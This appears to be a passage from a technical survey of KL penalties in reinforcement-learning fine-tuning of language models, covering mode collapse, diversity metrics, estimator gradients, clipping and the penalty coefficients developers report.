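The entropy of π_right is about 2.0 nats. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the limits of the model class. Those limits explain the move to three sequences, which the model can produce by copying the previous token, but not the move from three to one. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 is also always right and is closer to the base model than 000 alone, so it has a higher free energy at every λ. The model could represent this better solution, but the optimiser didn't find it.

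Dymetman found the same kind of failure in a larger model class that does contain π_right. With a weak penalty, exact gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse, so lowering λ gradually may help when the goal is a weak final penalty.

### How training can collapse when its optimum doesn't

A small calculation shows one cause. Suppose the base model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Gradient ascent on average reward, without a penalty, changes each score at the rate

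probability × (reward − average reward)

A and B earn the same reward, but A's score at first rises twice as fast because A is twice as probable. As A's lead grows, so does the gap between the two rates. The odds of A over B rise from 2 to 1 at the start to 5 to 1 when the model is right 90% of the time, 14 to 1 at 99% and 43 to 1 at 99.9%. The ideal optimum for any positive λ keeps the odds at 2 to 1.

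In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace collapse to how learning proceeds when the objective is average reward. They argue that too little exploration or too weak a penalty explains only part of it.

Random sampling is a second cause of diversity loss. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on them without a reward. To a first approximation, each response's probability stays the same on average, but the expected entropy falls. For example, a model that gives two answers equally often might move to 60:40 or, just as probably, to 40:60. The average is still 50:50, but either move lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, and the next round starts from the new split.

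The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. Huang, Yan and colleagues also tested a reward of −1 for every response and observed rare but steep drops in entropy. Their theory predicts such drops, and through them a fall in expected entropy, even though this reward punishes common responses most often and might be expected to spread probability more evenly across responses.

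Sampling also makes a collapse hard to reverse. Once a correct answer becomes rare, it seldom appears among sampled responses, so training seldom reinforces it. The KL penalty has the same weakness when it is estimated from the trained model's own samples.

### Measures of diversity

Entropy over whole responses is a poor measure of useful variety, since two solutions that differ only in wording count as different. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this with ModeBench, a set of tasks on which a program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it represents. They use four measures:

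- pass@K is the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability P, it equals 1 − (1 − P)^K.
- distinct@K is the expected number of different correct solutions among K answers.
- Pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD, is the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers represent different solutions. If solution c makes up a share q of the correct answers, PCMD is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares.
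- The effective number of solutions is 1/(1 − PCMD), which equals m when m solutions are equally common.

The first two measures rise with accuracy, so they can improve even as the model repeats itself more. PCMD depends only on the mix of correct solutions. If two correct solutions appear in a ratio of 15 to 1, PCMD is 0.12, or 1.13 effective solutions.

Reward training lowered PCMD in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B, across five tasks and three training methods. On a Python task, the base model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number was as low as 22.

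Much stronger models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts at a harder level of the benchmark. However, eight attempts at the same problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. Without an earlier version of the model for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the repetition comes from reward training.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

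In October 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues reported that they had tested the effect of penalty strength directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, using Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. Each task had 384 training problems and 128 test problems. They made eight passes through the training data, with 16 new responses per problem on each pass, and used six KL penalty values from 0.001 to 0.3.

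They compared the penalty with a replay method, which stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and keeps training on all of them equally. The table shows two tasks. PantryPlan asks for a set of ingredients that meets nutritional and other constraints, and MathIR asks for a sequence of steps that solves a linear equation.

| Task | Method | PCMD | Effective solutions | pass@8 |
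|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.931 | 14.5 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 2.3 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.099 | 1.1 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 1.04 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the strongest penalty preserved both diversity and success. The base model's PCMD was already 0.91, so staying close to it helped preserve diversity. Without a penalty, PCMD fell to zero. On MathIR, with the same penalty, the model solved only about a fifth of the problems within eight attempts and showed very little diversity. On graph colouring, replay gave a better combination of diversity and success than any of the penalties.

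With right-or-wrong rewards, an ideal optimiser would leave the proportions among correct answers unchanged, so PCMD on each problem would equal the base model's at every positive λ. In the experiment, however, a stronger penalty preserved more diversity, averaged over the three tasks where the base model gave enough correct answers to measure. The runs with weaker penalties must therefore have ended some way from their optimum, and training caused the collapse.

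The odds rule helps explain the low success rate on MathIR. At λ = 0.3, an ideal optimiser multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. If the base model solved every problem once in a thousand attempts, this would raise its success rate to 2.7% and its pass@8 to 0.20, close to the measured 0.207. At λ = 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the model would be right 96% of the time. So a penalty that is harmless on a task the base model can already do may block nearly all learning on a harder one.

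Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a similar trade-off in a much simpler setting. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random network of 100 points. They measured diversity as the average number of different correct paths the model found in 100 attempts at the same pair of endpoints.

Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100%, but diversity kept falling until the model gave only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs then fell. With a penalty, the model kept many paths but never reached full training accuracy, and raising λ increased diversity and reduced accuracy.

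They also prove that, on average, diversity can't recover even after the model stops making mistakes. This applies to training that gives every correct path a reward of 1 and never subtracts an average reward. Methods such as Dr. GRPO do subtract the average, so they make no reward-driven update when every response in a group is correct. This particular decline then stops, though the model may already have lost most of its alternatives.

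Their analysis also shows that once training with a penalty has settled, each possible next step has either the tilted probability that the theory predicts or a probability of zero. A penalty can therefore preserve alternatives that the model still uses, but it may not restore one that the model has already lost.

### Does the penalty protect diversity or only slow its loss?

Sinha and colleagues write that a KL penalty "merely opposes" the pressure towards collapse that comes from maximizing average reward, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* treats the penalty as a guarantee against collapse, but that guarantee applies only at the optimum, and the pressure acts before training gets there. In the example with answers A and B, exact gradient ascent with any positive λ would eventually bring the odds back to 2 to 1. If λ is small,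 the odds recover slowly, and when training uses sampled responses, B may disappear before they do.

The KL penalty also only weakly discourages a model from dropping responses. Dropping a set that makes up 10% of the base model's output, and scaling up the rest, gives a KL divergence from the base model of only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) gives this weakness as one reason the usual KL penalty failed to make long training runs both stable and productive.

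Several remedies change the training objective. Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. If the optimiser treats that division as a fixed weight at each step, training reinforces rare and common outcomes equally when their rewards are equal. The model then settles on probabilities proportional to reward, so all correct answers become equally likely. A KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only sets how close the model stays to its base. The method suits right-or-wrong rewards better than graded ones. With one outcome worth 1 and a thousand worth 0.1 each, the model would produce the best outcome only about 1% of the time.

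GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. They pick a good response z that the base model finds likely, and give every response y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + λ ( ln π0(z) − ln π0(y) )

The bonus for being rare exactly cancels the base model's preference, so the optimal distribution gives all responses above the threshold equal probability. In the task with 1 and 2, many runs then gave both numbers about equally often.

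The gains were smaller in open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B. With the usual KL penalty, the average number of functionally different answers was 4.14, compared with 3.88 for a standard method and 4.01 for the base model, with standard errors of about 0.24. With the reversed penalty, the average was 4.62. Every trained version scored lower than the base model on a measure of how much answers differ in meaning.

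This remedy is risky when the reward is a learned proxy. Among the responses that pass the threshold, it gives the largest bonus to those least likely under the base model, and a reward model's scores tend to be least reliable for such responses.

Another approach is to match π_right directly by minimising KL(π_right ‖ π), which becomes very large if the model drops a correct answer. Dymetman cites 2026 experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues in which objectives closer to this one preserved more diversity but lost some accuracy. The loss of accuracy can be severe if the network can't represent the target. In the three-token example, the best model by this criterion was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model.

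In October 2026, Huang, Yan and colleagues introduced a conditional KL penalty that addresses the loss of accuracy. For right-or-wrong rewards, the ordinary KL divergence is the sum of three parts, which measure changes in the success rate, the mix of correct answers and the mix of wrong answers. An ordinary penalty therefore penalizes a higher success rate even if neither mix changes. The conditional penalty instead controls drift in the mix of correct answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues report that it preserves diversity and restricts reward gains less than the ordinary penalty does.

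Replay avoids having to rediscover rare answers. Across the five tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised average pass@8 by 0.34. It also raised PCMD by 0.29 on the tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could compare that metric. The runs used the same number of new responses, but replay needed extra computation for the stored ones. Replay can preserve only answers the model has already found. On PantryPlan, where the base model began with many solutions, the strong KL penalty kept far more of them.

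## Real training runs: reward reached and penalties chosen

Reinforcement learning often leaves a model less varied than the optimum would be, and the model can also reach a lower reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured that shortfall in reward by estimating the whole reward-KL frontier for two tasks and comparing real training runs with it.

### Estimating the frontier from samples

The estimate described earlier weights scored responses from the base model by exp(r/λ). The gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. The distance K is the weighted average reward divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the average weight. The same responses can be reused for every λ, so varying λ traces the curve of gain against K. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 responses per prompt and values of λ from 10 down to 0.01.

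In the rice example with λ = 1, four draws of A, A, B and C match the base probabilities, so they give the exact answer, a gain of 0.695 at 0.338 nats. But four draws miss C 32% of the time. For example, draws of A, A, A and B would give a gain of only 0.225 at 0.118 nats.

A small λ makes this problem worse because it puts most of the weight on a few high-scoring responses. For normally distributed rewards, a weighted sample of n responses is about as informative as n × exp(−2K) unweighted ones. Ten thousand weighted responses are then equivalent to about 1,350 unweighted ones when K is 1 nat, 180 at 2 nats and 25 at 3 nats.

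The frontier is easier to estimate than this suggests. A sample without the rarest good responses understates both the gain and the distance at a given λ, so the estimated point moves back along the curve more than it falls below it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that curves from 1,000 and 10,000 responses per prompt nearly coincided over most of the range. With 10 or 100 responses, the curves were too low and ended too early.

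The far end of the curve is less reliable. With 10,000 responses, the estimated distance can't exceed 9.21 nats, and the frontier for one of the two tasks ends at 9.14. At that point, nearly all the weight is on the single best response in each sample. If the rewards were normal, that response would score 3.85 standard deviations above average, while the true frontier at that distance is 4.28. The estimate would be about 10% too low, so a trained model could score slightly above the estimated curve without contradicting any theorem.

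### PPO and GRPO against the frontier

The first task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model of the same size. The second was to reply safely to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions designed to elicit harmful answers. The base model and the reward model for the second task were both versions of Zephyr-7B.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO and Dr. GRPO both compare each response with the average of its group. The table gives the highest gain each method reached within the frontier's KL range, which ends at 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 7.96 for TL;DR.

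| Method | Gain, BeaverTails | Share of frontier's top gain | Gain, TL;DR | Share of frontier's top gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two best PPO runs on TL;DR out of their main comparison because those runs were so noisy. The run they used instead gained 0.187, or 48%.

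The plotted curves show both PPO and GRPO well below the frontier at every distance tested. These gains alone don't establish that, because they are the best anywhere in the range and don't compare the methods at equal distance. On a square-root frontier, 77% of the top gain takes only 59% of the nats, so a GRPO run that stopped at 5.4 nats could have gained that much while on the frontier.

Best-of-N lies on or near the frontier throughout. At the largest N, this is partly because best-of-10,000 returns the top score among 10,000 draws, and the estimated frontier also ends at the top score in a sample of that size. The agreement at smaller N is better evidence that best-of-N is close to optimal, and it fits the earlier calculation for normal rewards, in which best-of-N achieved over 90% of the ideal gain.

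### How much of the gap is poor tuning?

The comparison used 56 training runs. On BeaverTails, the 13 GRPO runs had penalties from 0.003 to 0.02 and gained between 1.886 and 2.117. All of these gains are well below 2.764, so modest changes to these settings probably wouldn't close the gap. PPO was much more sensitive to its settings, with gains from 0.918 to 2.084 on BeaverTails and from 0.011 to 0.214 on TL;DR, so a wider search could well find a better PPO run.

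The runs also varied for reasons other than the penalty. Two GRPO runs on BeaverTails had the same listed penalty, learning rate, batch size and group size, yet one gained 1.909 and the other 2.104.

An ideal optimiser gains more reward as λ falls, but the GRPO run on TL;DR with almost no penalty (λ = 0.00001) gained only 0.175, the least of the 15 runs. Runs with λ between 0.05 and 0.1 gained 0.249 to 0.282. The table counts only gains within 7.96 nats, and a run with almost no penalty can use up that distance on changes that barely raise the reward. The result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty gave PPO more proxy reward at the same distance.

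The results can't show whether larger models come closer to the frontier, because each task had only one base model and the two tasks also differed in their data and reward models.

Part of the gap may be unavoidable for any trained network. Best-of-N scores finished responses, whereas a trained model has to predict what will score well as it writes. If rewards are normally distributed and the network can learn to predict only half of their variance, its gain at a given distance is at most 71% of the ideal. The half it can't predict may consist largely of the reward model's errors, in which case users lose little. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured only the reward that the methods were optimising, so their comparison doesn't show that best-of-N gives better answers. Best-of-10,000 also has to generate 10,000 responses for every one it returns.

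A smaller experiment suggests that reward and distance don't fully capture quality. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR with PPO and with their own method, KLQ, at a range of penalties. They also trained a dialogue model. The two methods reached similar rewards at similar distances, and the curves were noisy enough that reward didn't always rise with KL. Yet GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred KLQ's answers at every penalty strength on both tasks. This result is tentative because it rests on only 32 prompts per task.

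### Nats per token and nats per response

We can compare these distances with a figure from another training run only if we know what that figure measures. Brown and colleagues explain that the KL divergence for whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

A small per-token average in a training log can mean a large distance over a whole response. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, the distance of best-of-N with about 60,000 draws, and to 200 nats over 20,000 tokens of reasoning. If training doubles the length of the responses while the per-token average stays the same, the total distance doubles, but the log doesn't show it.

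The penalty coefficient, λ, can be just as misleading. The usual version of GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group, so λ is in standard deviations per nat. If rewards are normally distributed, the ideal optimum is 1/(2λ²) nats from the base model, or 50 nats at λ = 0.1, about 310 at 0.04 and 500,000 at 0.001. Penalties this small hardly restrain an ideal optimiser. A real run with such a penalty stays closer to its base than that optimum mainly because it takes a limited number of small steps.

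### A correct estimate can have the wrong gradient

Developers estimate KL from the tokens the model happens to sample. The simplest estimate, k1, is the log-ratio ln(π/π0) of the sampled token. It is right on average but often negative. A second estimate, k3, is

π0/π − 1 − ln(π0/π)

which has the same average and is never negative. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used k1 for InstructGPT, and DeepSeekMath, the project that introduced GRPO, used k3.

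Suppose the trained model gives two tokens equal probability and the base model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144 nats. The k1 estimate is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second, while the k3 estimate is 0.193 and 0.095. Both average 0.144, but k3 varies far less.

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, however, and a good estimate of the divergence may not have a good gradient. PPO traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward, as Lambert explains, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it directly. Differentiating the estimate for a sampled token leaves out how changing the model changes which tokens it samples.

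With k1 in the loss, that omission removes the penalty's whole average effect. The gradient of ln(π/π0) is the gradient of ln π, which averages to zero over the model's own samples because probabilities sum to one. The KL estimate in the log still looks sensible, but the penalty adds only noise to training.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradient for each of the four combinations and tested them all on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

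| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | That of the reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better. At λ = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on physics, chemistry and biology questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the differences were 16% and 4%.

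The last row describes the standard GRPO setting. It penalises something close to KL(π0 ‖ π), so its λ isn't the λ of the tilted distribution. Suppose the base model gets a one-token answer right 10% of the time, λ is 0.1, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The optimal policy is right 99.96% of the time under the ordinary penalty and 91% under the reversed one. Using the tilted distribution to choose λ for a standard GRPO run would therefore solve a slightly different problem.

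DeepSeek found another fault of k3 while training *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a large open model. The gradient of k3 weights each sampled token by π0/π, so a token with probability 0.1 under the base model and 0.0001 under the current model gets a weight of 1,000 on the rare occasions when it is sampled. DeepSeek traced noisy updates and unstable training to such tokens. Its fix multiplies the estimate by the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older model that generated the response. Shah and colleagues note that a correction of this kind gives the right gradient for the token-level divergence. Correcting for whole responses would require the ratio for the entire text, which varies enormously when responses are long.

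### Clipped log-ratios

A few responses with extreme log-ratios can dominate an estimate of KL, so some developers clip each log-ratio to between −τ and τ. PPO instead clips the ratio between the model and its own recent version, which doesn't limit the model's total distance from the base.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping changes the objective by up to λ times the average amount cut off. Using more samples doesn't reduce this error. Suppose 1% of a model's responses have a log-ratio of 1,000. Those responses add 10 nats to the true divergence, but only 0.1 to the estimate when log-ratios are clipped at τ = 10.

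Clipping also makes the estimate less noisy, so there is a trade-off in choosing τ. For n prompts with m responses each, Tang and colleagues find that their error bound is smallest when the share of responses clipped is

2 × [ √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ) + √( ln(4/δ) / (2nm) ) ]

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05 and eight responses per prompt, the rule clips 13% of responses for 1,000 prompts and 4% for 10,000.

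The rule is designed for measuring a given model's objective accurately. In training, clipping also stops the penalty from growing once a response is τ nats from the base, and the bound doesn't account for this. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 10, a response 10 nats from the base and one 50 nats from it both lose one point of reward.

### Steering the KL to a target

Early work on language models offered a way to avoid guessing λ. Shah and colleagues trace KL penalties for sequence models to 2017, and their use with rewards learned from human preferences to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues also described a controller that adjusts λ during training to hold the KL near a chosen target. After each batch it computes the relative error

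e = (measured KL − target) / target

limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies λ by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, λ rises by 1%. No single update changes λ by more than 2%, so a tenfold increase takes at least 117 updates.

With the controller, the developer sets a KL target instead of a penalty, and λ adapts to the scale of the rewards. A poorly chosen target can still do harm. If the base model answers a right-or-wrong question correctly a quarter of the time, a target above 1.386 nats can't raise the reward any further. With a target of 6 nats, the controller would keep lowering λ until the model had drifted another 4.6 nats with no gain in reward. The controller also relies on the KL estimate, so any error from clipping directly affects λ.

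### What developers report

Recent papers mostly report fixed coefficients, many of them very small. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 0.001 with a reward for accuracy and format. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same value on grade-school mathematics. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason while using tools, sets the coefficient to zero, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, has no penalty. The table lists these alongside runs already described. For Monteiro Paes and colleagues, it shows the GRPO run with the highest gain on each task.

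| Run | Reward | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, TL;DR | Learned from preferences | 0.07 |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, BeaverTails | Learned from preferences | 0.02 |
| Shah and colleagues, number puzzles | Checked by program | 0.005 |
| *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* | Accuracy and format | 0.001 |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, mathematics | Exact match | 0.001 |
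| *DeepTool* | Process-supervised | 0 |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Accuracy × format | No penalty |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Rules for reasoning and agent tasks; a model judging by rubrics for general tasks | Varies by domain, weak or none for some, such as mathematics |

In this small set, the coefficients are larger where the reward is a learned model of preferences, which makes sense because a learned reward gives the optimiser more errors to exploit. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a model for scientific peer review, uses a still larger coefficient of 0.1, and its developers say they included the penalty to prevent over-optimization.

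Most of these are research runs, and only a few are releases of finished models. They are good evidence of which settings people choose, but a reported coefficient doesn't show that anyone tried the alternatives, or how far the model moved from its base. DeepTool trained for at most 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which limits how far the model can move even with no penalty. A run with a small penalty and ten times as many steps might end up much further from its base.

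Developers also measure KL from different reference models. In some of its experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* trains models from scratch with a KL coefficient of 0.04, but it penalises distance from the version that generated the latest responses. This limits how far the model moves in each round but doesn't directly limit the total distance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a similar distance to decide which below-average responses are too out of date to learn from. The final stage of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) minimises the KL divergence from more than ten specialist models to combine their skills. A low value there means the model has learned from these teachers, but it could still be far from its original base. DeepSeek computes that divergence over the entire vocabulary because estimates from single sampled tokens often made training unstable.

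### The case for dropping the penalty

When a program checks the answer, the reward has fewer errors for the model to exploit, which removes one of the main reasons for staying close to the base. A penalty can also block learning on hard problems, as it did in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiment with linear equations.

Some experimental evidence favours training without a penalty. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and the run with no penalty did best. They also compared penalties from 0.05 to 1 on mathematics, where performance fell as λ rose. Theory predicts part of this fall. If the base model is right half the time, an ideal optimiser is right 73% of the time at λ = 1, 97% at λ = 0.3, and almost always at 0.1 or below. Any loss of accuracy from a penalty of 0.1 or less must therefore come from the way training proceeds. *DeepSeek-V3.2*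 likewise reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in domains such as mathematics.

Memory limits can also be a reason to leave out the penalty, since computing it normally means keeping a copy of the base model in memory. *Aryabhata 2* omitted it because the two H100 processors available couldn't hold both models. That choice is therefore not evidence about which setting would have produced the better model.

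### The case for keeping it

The strongest evidence for a penalty comes from asynchronous training, in which one set of processors generates responses while another updates the model. This saves time, but the model learns from responses that an older version wrote. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on number puzzles and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Training without a penalty was unstable. A penalty of 0.005 stabilized it on the puzzles, as long as they used k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Both options also worked on mathematics.

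With a right-or-wrong reward on its original scale and a penalty of 0.005, the ideal model's odds of a correct answer are about 10⁸⁷ times the base model's. The penalty has practically no effect on how often the ideal model is right, so its benefit here must come from how it changes the path of training. It slightly discourages drift that earns no reward, since 100 nats of such drift subtract half a point of reward.

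Other methods may do the same job. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work in which regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy closed the gap between training with a penalty and training without one. After several replacements, though, the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original base. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed on tasks with rare rewards when its penalty was removed, but that penalty was also measured from a recent version of the model. Both results support some limit on how fast a model changes, but they are weaker evidence for a limit on how far it ends up from the base.

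Checking only the final answer also misses other properties of the response. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a penalty on length and a reward for keeping to one language, which a correctness test would not cover. A KL penalty discourages every kind of drift, including kinds that nobody anticipated, and a weak one can help preserve alternative solutions. DeepSeek also trains on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. Because the same weights produce all the answers, weakening the penalty on mathematics prompts may also affect answers to other prompts.
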